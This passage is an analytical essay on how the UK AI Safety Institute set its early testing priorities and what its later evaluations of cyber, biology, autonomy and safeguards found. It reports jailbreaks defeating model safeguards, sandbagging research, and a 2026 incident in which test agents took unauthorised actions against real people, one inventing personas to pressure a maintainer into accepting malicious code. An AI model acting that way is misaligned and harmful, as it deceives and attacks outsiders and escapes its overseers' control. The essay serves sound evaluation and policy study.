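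Company influence is easier to find in how the AI Safety Institute tested models than in which risks it chose. For *Safety first?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, interviewed dozens of people who worked on evaluations. Many of the evaluators said that current practice suited companies better than the public or regulators. Companies tended to test for performance and for anything that might damage their reputations. A chatbot that explained how to grow a pathogen would do such damage, but so would one that made racist remarks, so concern for reputation would lead to work on bias as much as on biological risks.

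### The harms already under way

On 30 October 2023, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners told Sunak in an open letter that his summit was a "missed opportunity". Cantwell-Corn (2023) announced the letter in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* for Connected by Data, which had organised it with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main American union federation, the AFL-CIO. They called the summit a "closed door event" that was too concerned with remote existential risks. They wrote that AI was already harming millions of people, who might be sacked by an algorithm or unfairly profiled by a lender because of their postcode.

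Two days later, some of the few civil society groups and experts at the summit issued their own statement, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). They argued that a decade of evidence already justified compulsory testing and transparency, and that companies must not "mark their own homework", a phrase Hogarth and Sunak had both used in arguing for a state testing team. One signatory was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, so the dispute wasn't simply between people worried about present harms and those worried about future ones.

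These groups were mainly criticising the government, but their criticism implied that it chose remote risks because it had consulted the wrong people. Kate Bell of the TUC complained that working people had not been given "a seat at the table", and said "tech bros and politicians" shouldn't be the only ones shaping AI.

The dates give this explanation some support. The government disbanded its AI Council, an outside advisory body, on 7 July 2023, and the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation on 9 September. Between those dates it announced the taskforce's board, which had no ethicist and nobody from a campaign group or union. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, told the peers that the government needed to be more agile and hadn't lost interest in responsible innovation. The Edinburgh Futures Institute took the opposite view in a blog post, arguing that no safety-critical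 field had ever learned more about a tool's safety by narrowing who counted as an expert.

However, DSIT hired Trail of Bits to work on cyber while the ethics board still existed. The AI Council was also not an obvious advocate for the letter's concerns, because its job included promoting the growth and adoption of AI.

The word "remote" also fits the taskforce's first choices poorly. Criminals were already using AI, and cyberattacks harm ordinary people too, as Hogarth's WannaCry example showed. Biology was a more speculative choice. The letter's main target was existential risk, which the summit discussed but the taskforce ranked lower.

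A bigger difficulty is that most of the harms in the letter come from ordinary software used by employers, lenders and police forces. Testing GPT-4 would not have shown whether a warehouse's scheduling system was sacking people unfairly. Reordering the tests by Hogarth's team would have achieved little, because to act on the letter the government would have needed regulators with powers over those organisations.

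*Seizing the ‘AI moment’* (Davies and Birtwistle, 2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, came out on 7 September, the day of the taskforce's first progress report. Davies and Birtwistle argued that a system's risks depend on where people use it as well as on how capable it is. They divided AI harms into accidents, misuse, harms in the supply chain (such as poor working conditions for the people who prepare data) and damage to social or economic structures. Biology and cyber both belong under misuse, so by this measure the taskforce had started with a narrow range of AI harms.

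But Davies and Birtwistle welcomed the government's investment in studying the most advanced systems, because so much industry research was opaque. They didn't think attention to one kind of harm had to take attention away from another, since testing before release would help with many of them. That is true of testing methods, but less so of a team with 10 experts, which can use a method on only a few problems at once.

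### The Lords committee's verdict

The peers who had questioned Hogarth published their report on 2 February 2024. They supported the government's general approach and called the Bletchley summit a significant achievement, but thought the government's attention was moving "too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, had told them the government had "pivoted" into a "tunnel of safety and security risks". The Open Data Institute blamed big technology companies for the summit's narrow agenda.

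The peers' call for the government to "rebalance" sounds like the open letter, but their main worry was that Britain would fall behind commercially and come to depend on a few foreign companies. They mostly wanted a shift towards opportunities such as computing power, skills and university spin-outs, though they also wanted more attention to near-term risks.

One assessment of the risks from large language models used the scale in the government's National Risk Register. On that scale, a "moderate" event kills 41 to 200 people or costs hundreds of millions of pounds, and a "catastrophic" one kills more than 1,000 or costs tens of billions.

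| Risk | The peers' judgement | The taskforce's order in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Immediate, with minor to moderate effects; far more destructive tools possible later | First |
| Biological attacks | Potentially catastrophic; unlikely within three years but possible | First |
| Chemical attacks | Same as biological attacks | Second |
| AI-made child sexual abuse images | Immediate | Not a stated priority |
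| Disinformation | Immediate, especially before elections | Not a stated priority |
| Bias and discrimination | Already a problem; needs better tests and safeguards | Smaller effort |
| Existential risk | Almost certainly not within three years; very probably not within ten | Autonomy, a related subject, second |

The table supports cyber as a first choice, but it supports biology only if the size of a possible disaster matters more than how soon it might happen. In the peers' view, disinformation deserved more attention than it got. However, they judged the risks only over the next three years.

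The peers thought the government as a whole was too preoccupied with extreme risks, but they still wanted the institute to publish, "as an immediate priority", an assessment of how AI might lead to a catastrophe and what the warning signs would be. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, had told them that scientists had well-understood warning indicators for pandemics but none for catastrophes caused by AI. The peers also wanted ethicists and social scientists among the institute's advisers, and better ways to detect societal harms.

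Their report is therefore weak support for the view that Hogarth's team had its priorities backwards. The spending they reported is also inconclusive, because the published figures don't divide the money by risk. About 87 per cent of the institute's £35.5 million budget for 2023–24 was for capital, and the rest was for running costs such as salaries.

### The government's reply

In her reply of 17 April, Donelan (2024) wrote that the first stage of the institute's work would cover misuse, loss of control and societal harms "as set out in the paper", meaning the government's October 2023 discussion paper. Under misuse she listed cyber, biological and chemical risks. This is a fair description of the agenda, but it would be misleading as an account of where the agenda came from, because the paper came out after Hogarth had chosen the priorities.

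Her better answer to the charge of narrowness was that other people in government were handling the other risks. A testing team can reasonably specialise if someone is responsible for every risk. The Home Office's responsibilities included election security, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new Central AI Risk Function in DSIT kept a register of AI risks that covered bias as well as catastrophes.

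This defence fits 2024 better than the summer of 2023, when the taskforce chose its priorities. The government had proposed its central AI functions in March 2023, and nearly a year later the peers complained that it was staffing them too slowly. In April 2024 Donelan was still promising to consult on the new team's risk framework. Hogarth could have known that someone was supposed to look after the other risks, but he couldn't have relied on a finished system.

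Stowell (2024), the chair of the Lords committee, welcomed much of the reply on 2 May but asked for more. According to Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must ‘go beyond’ current approach to LLMs*, the committee wanted ministers to make AI competition an explicit policy aim.

In a further letter on 16 May, Donelan (2024) addressed the fear of regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they are meant to oversee. She said the government had brought technical experts in-house "without compromising our impartiality", and that many of them had worked at leading AI companies. In-house experts make a department less dependent on what companies tell it, but they protect less against groupthink, which the peers had also warned about, if they all learned the subject in the same few places. Her letter didn't take up the peers' suggestion of appointing people to attack the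 government's policies from outside, as red-teamers attack a model.

### The evidence in favour of the choice

Several witnesses gave the committee evidence that supports the taskforce's order of priorities, though they may not have meant to defend it. Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group said that language models made attackers more efficient and lowered the barriers to entry, but didn't make attackers dramatically more capable. The peers added that even moderate gains could be damaging to badly prepared organisations, citing the WannaCry attack on the NHS. This is a good argument for starting with cyber because it doesn't depend on any future breakthrough.

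For biology, they cited a June 2023 paper by Kevin Esvelt and colleagues. It reported that language models could identify pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, explain how to engineer them and suggest suppliers who were unlikely to raise the alarm. This evidence matters more than most because, unlike the October papers or RAND's results, it was public before Hogarth named biology as a priority.

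This evidence fits well with what one would expect if published warnings drove the choice. But it was about what models would tell people, and it didn't establish that anyone could carry out an attack with their help. There is no public record that Hogarth relied on it. The peers also cited an April 2023 paper on an AI system equipped with chemistry tools, which could have supported an equally early start on chemical weapons.

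McLean told the peers that the government's work remained balanced even though its public rhetoric had changed. The peers found some support for this, including university research programmes and a £400,000 competition for ways to make AI fairer. The competition was tiny next to the taskforce's £100 million, but the research programmes were much larger. Those programmes make it more reasonable for a small security-minded team to have left fairness mostly to others.

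Sunak made the most practical argument for the order, that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. AISI later argued similarly that state evaluators had a unique ability to bring national security information into their tests. By this reasoning, biology, chemistry and cyber should come before bias, which is close to what happened, but it doesn't explain why chemistry came second.

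### Insiders looking back

Government insiders told TIME in January 2025 that democracies could influence important decisions about advanced AI only if they had the technical ability to examine it. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, said those decisions should belong to a body that was "genuinely representing people". Both are reasons to have an institute, whichever risk it tested first.

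In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, the institute's departing chief scientist, came closer to explaining the order. He described a range of risks from those "present today" to those that have "yet to appear". Developers broadly agree on how someone might misuse a model to make a biological weapon and have built safeguards against it, which the institute's staff can try to break. Loss of control is harder because people disagree about whether it's plausible and what it would look like. When the institute began studying how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, no company had defences in place, so the institute's researchers had to simulate some and then attack them.

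Irving's account explains better than the network theory why biological misuse might come before loss of control. It doesn't explain why misuse came before bias, which was already present in 2023 and which researchers already knew how to test for. Irving joined the institute only in April 2024, long after the taskforce had chosen its priorities, and he was describing the work once it was under way. The people who set the order may have had other reasons.

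Later commentators have been more interested in what became of the institute. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, described Britain turning sharply away from AI safety in 2025 as it moved closer to American priorities. That shift may help explain why the institute put "security" in its name, but biology and cyber had come first since 2023, when both countries had different governments.

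None of Nitarshan Rajkumar, Clifford or Sunak seems to have published an account of why biology and cyber came first. Rajkumar probably knows more than almost anyone about the taskforce's first weeks, since he was DSIT's only frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reports that he left the civil service in August 2024 and describes him as a leading figure behind the summit.

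## What later government tests found on the same risks

Tests the institute published between May 2024 and December 2026 found that AI improved very quickly in the risk areas Hogarth's team put first in 2023. That's a good reason to have started early, because testers need a baseline from before a model becomes dangerous. But better results on hacking exercises don't mean that anyone has attacked a hospital, or that a government has acted on the results. There is much less evidence about harm and government decisions than about capabilities.

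### The first published results

In May 2024 the AI Safety Institute published test results for five publicly available language models. It identified the models by colour instead of name, so readers couldn't tell which company's model had done worst.

The chemistry and biology test was a clear improvement on the microbiology quiz from Bletchley because it compared the models with human experts. The experts, who had PhDs or relevant work experience, answered the same kinds of question as the models, with web search and up to an hour for each. The test had more than 600 unpublished questions, and most of the models did about as well as the experts.

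In the cyber tests, the models tried "capture the flag" puzzles, where the solver must find hidden text. The best models solved more than half of 83 puzzles for secondary school pupils but made little progress on 12 for university students.

Three of the models also worked as agents on software tasks. Two completed 20 to 40 per cent of the tasks that would take an expert less than an hour, but none of the longer ones, which could take up to 20 hours. They made good plans but then failed to check their work or correct early mistakes, much as ARC Evals' agents had in 2023.

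Safeguards had the worst test results. When the AI Safety Institute tried simple attacks on four models, each model answered almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. The attacks didn't make the answers noticeably less accurate.

On these results, biology looked more urgent than cyber, because the models already had expert-level knowledge of biology but could hack only at the level of a school competition. The institute published nothing on societal harms in this first set, but said it was researching them.

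### Biology and chemistry

In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, the institute drew on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. Its main trends were:

| Ability | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | 40% below (2022) | 60% above (2025) |
| Cyber tasks for someone new to the job | Under 9% completed (late 2023) | 50% completed (2025) |
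| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% completed (late 2023) | Over 40% completed (mid-2025) |
| Simplified steps towards self-replication | Under 5% completed (early 2023) | Over 60% completed (summer 2025) |

The experts averaged only 38 per cent on the biology questions, so a lead of 60 per cent puts the best models at about 61 per cent. The lead is less dramatic than it sounds, but it is still a big change in three years.

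AISI got a more important result when it asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a difficult laboratory procedure, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. The odds of writing workable instructions were 4.7 times as high for those with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI gave no success rates for the two groups, but if one in ten people had succeeded with the internet alone, that ratio would mean about one in three succeeded with a model.

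This was the kind of uplift study that the taskforce had no time to run in 2023. RAND had found no clear benefit from the models available that summer, while AISI found a large benefit from later models. The two studies used different tasks, so the change in results may not be due to the models alone, but it suggests that RAND's reassuring result quickly went out of date.

Models can also write laboratory instructions more easily than novices can follow them. AISI reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It published no figures for this, and the link may exist only because more motivated novices asked more questions. Models still struggled to do some longer design tasks from start to finish.

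By October 2026 AISI was also studying the specialised biology software that had worried officials in 2023. It found that developers of open protein models could keep dangerous knowledge out of their models by filtering the training data, but that further training might put it back.

### Cyber

AI's cyber capability started further behind and then advanced faster. The Trends Report estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling about every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reported that the institute had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months in February. That change raises the implied yearly growth in task length from nearly threefold to almost sixfold. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends.

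AISI measured a task's length by how long it would take a human expert. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The measure is rough because the institute timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. It also had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so by then the tests were too easy to show how good the best models were.

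The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 per cent on the institute's expert-level tasks. No model had completed a task at that level before 2025.

The institute therefore relied more on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into over many steps. In late 2025, models still struggled with the early stages of one range. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range, though the network was small and weakly defended.

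AISI then spent five months working with the American security firm SpecterOps to build a much harder range called Zero Energy. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises organisations on cyber defence, helped review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reported that both OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed, although nobody had planted a way in. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

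Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the cyber range "to hold for a lot longer".

Zorz (2026) explained in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards were off. The network had automatic protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack, and a configuration mistake gave the models better access than AISI had intended. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations depend on. However, Zorz noted that a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

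Even in this test, AISI didn't directly measure uplift, or how much the models would help a human attacker. That matters less than it did in 2023, because the attacker's own skill is no longer the main obstacle when a model can do the whole job.

### Autonomy

The early results seemed to support the taskforce's lower ranking of autonomy. Even in 2025, models were much better at the first steps of self-replication, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at copying themselves and keeping the copies running. AISI warned that its tasks were simpler than real-world ones, and it had seen no model try to replicate itself spontaneously.

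The institute also looked for "sandbagging", when a model deliberately does badly on a test. Models could do this when told to. An automated search of more than 2,700 records from past tests found no unprompted reasoning about sandbagging, though a few models had identified the situation as a test and behaved differently.

The most worrying evidence came by accident, from a routine cyber test in July 2026 described in AISI's *Incident Report*. Agents had to solve a simulated network. The institute ran the test 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

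In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

This was stronger evidence than Apollo Research's insider-trading demonstration at Bletchley, because nobody was looking for deception and the maintainer was real.

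But AISI had made the behaviour easier. It had given the agents open internet access, turned off the companies' cyber filters and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. A mistake in some instructions also led agents to think they couldn't solve the task within its limits. It wasn't clear when the agents understood that their actions were real. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

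In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made similar unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. So the problem wasn't limited to one company's model or one badly designed test. The results also suggest that the taskforce's categories overlapped more than they appeared to, since a test meant to measure misuse produced the institute's best evidence on loss of control.

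### Safeguards

Safeguards improved, but not everywhere. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a way past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. AISI's testers eventually found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried.

Biology was one of the best-defended subjects, and many other kinds of harmful request got past the safeguards much more easily. The strength of a model's safeguards seemed to depend mostly on how much work the company had put into them, and more capable models weren't reliably safer.

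Some of the gains may also be temporary. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that could defeat the best-defended systems. Open-weight models are an even harder problem because users can remove their safeguards.

### How the 2023 forecasts turned out

Before the Bletchley summit, officials published an assessment of AI risks to 2025 that holds up fairly well. They gave AI a 25 to 35 per cent chance of fully automating computer hacking by 2025. In the institute's tests, AI had not done so by then, but a few months later models were completing simple simulated attacks by themselves.

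| 2023 forecast for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI fully automates hacking: unlikely | Not by the end of 2025; models first completed a simulated attack unaided in April 2026 |
| Open-source models overtake the leading commercial ones: highly unlikely | They didn't; they were four to eight months behind in late 2025 |
| Physical supplies still hinder sophisticated physical attacks: almost certain | The institute's published tests cover knowledge and skills, not supplies |
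| Political and social risks become as significant as digital ones | Unclear; AISI found little effect on voters' knowledge |

One outcome can't prove that a probability was right. A forecast of one in four would still have been reasonable if hacking had been fully automated in 2025. The forecast's bigger weakness was its short horizon, because a minister who read only that full automation was "unlikely" by 2025 would have had little warning of what came in 2026.

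The UK government had also expected AI to amplify existing risks more than it created new ones. In another part of the assessment, it said cyberattacks would probably become faster, more effective and larger, according to CIR Magazine's *Report warns AI could worsen cyber threat*. Three years later, NCSC officials similarly wrote in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI was unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. The July incident fits this pattern less well because no human attacker was involved.

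Officials were more cautious in their predictions about agents. In *Future risks of frontier AI*, GO-Science wrote that truly autonomous agents would need better reasoning, planning, memory and self-correction. In the AI Safety Institute's May 2024 progress report, Hogarth still called capable agents only a possibility and said he was uncertain what to expect by the end of 2025. A model that works for 15 hours on a hardened network and repairs its own tools clearly has much of what GO-Science thought was missing.

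### Whether real harm followed

For most of this period, cyber capabilities grew much faster than reported harm. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software companies were fixing flaws at record rates by September 2026, but attacks had not risen comparably. Officials were still saying something similar in early November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

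Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements may be about different things, since the earlier one concerned attackers exploiting the flood of newly discovered flaws. The agency said none of the weaknesses under attack were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining existing hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access.

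The harm in the NCSC's account came from attackers using cheaper models against organisations that had neglected basic security. This differs somewhat from what the institute's hardest tests measured. Zero Energy, for example, tests whether the best model can break into a well-defended network. The cheaper models are improving too. In 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025.

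AISI's biology results cover what models and their users can do, and include no actual attack. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* mentioned a study of terrorist groups getting past chatbots' safeguards to plan attacks, but didn't connect it to biological weapons. Three years without a biological attack is weak evidence either way, because such attacks were already very rare.

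### Whether the tests changed any decisions

After the July incident, AISI decided to require staff to justify giving agents internet access and to monitor tests as they ran. It admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider its earlier, looser approach as models improved.

The tests also influenced official advice. When AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI had changed "the risk calculus" for all of them. It is harder to find out how many organisations acted on the advice.

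It is harder to tell whether the institute's testing led companies to improve their safeguards. The institute gave its detailed findings to each developer in 2024. Officials said in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) that the institute was already helping companies find and fix weaknesses before their systems were in wide use. That help could explain some of the improvement in biological safeguards. But the institute credited the improvement to extra layers of protection that several companies had added, and the companies might have added these without its help.

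The *Trends Report* gives no example of a company delaying or cancelling a release because of a test. GPT-6.2 Astra shows how hard it is to tell whether a test affected a release. AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI launched it a few days later. Constantin reported that OpenAI gave it a "Critical" cyber rating at launch, which OpenAI uses for models that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general goal. AISI said its results supported the rating, but OpenAI had already said from its own early tests that it couldn't rule out that level.

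### From safety to security

When Peter Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. DIGIT reported that the institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which partly answers Neil Lawrence's question to the Lords about why defence wasn't involved.

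Ministers and the institute described the change differently. Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected "the priorities that they have always focused on" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* quoted him as saying that the institute's work "won't change", but also reported that the institute would no longer focus on bias. Ten months later, the institute's director wrote in AISI's review of the year that it had moved to "a clearer, more focused remit".

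The institute's published work supports parts of each account. In November 2024 AISI still listed "the impacts on society" among the areas its tests covered, and it kept studying them after its name changed, publishing research on voters, persuasion, flattery by chatbots and productivity at work. But none of the titles on AISI's blog between February 2024 and October 2026 mentions bias or discrimination. The name change confirmed that the societal work wouldn't include bias, which had already rarely appeared in the institute's results since the Bletchley demonstrations.

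AISI found that larger models were better at changing people's political opinions, and that training a model specifically to persuade helped even more. The same methods tended to make models less accurate. However, in an experiment on political questions, people who used a chatbot were about as well informed afterward as people who searched the internet.

A third of people in a UK survey had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year. When one companion service went down, posts in an online community for its users rose to more than 30 times the usual number, and many users described withdrawal symptoms. The institute took up this subject partly because of well-known cases in which people had come to harm without any hacking or pathogens being involved.

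It is hard to use the later results as proof that the taskforce chose correctly, because models became better at almost everything. Someone who had put persuasion first in 2023 could also point to rising scores. There is no comparable series of results for bias. The institute could have repeated its 2023 career-advice test on each new model fairly easily, which would have helped show whether models still steer the teenager with less affluent parents away from diplomacy.
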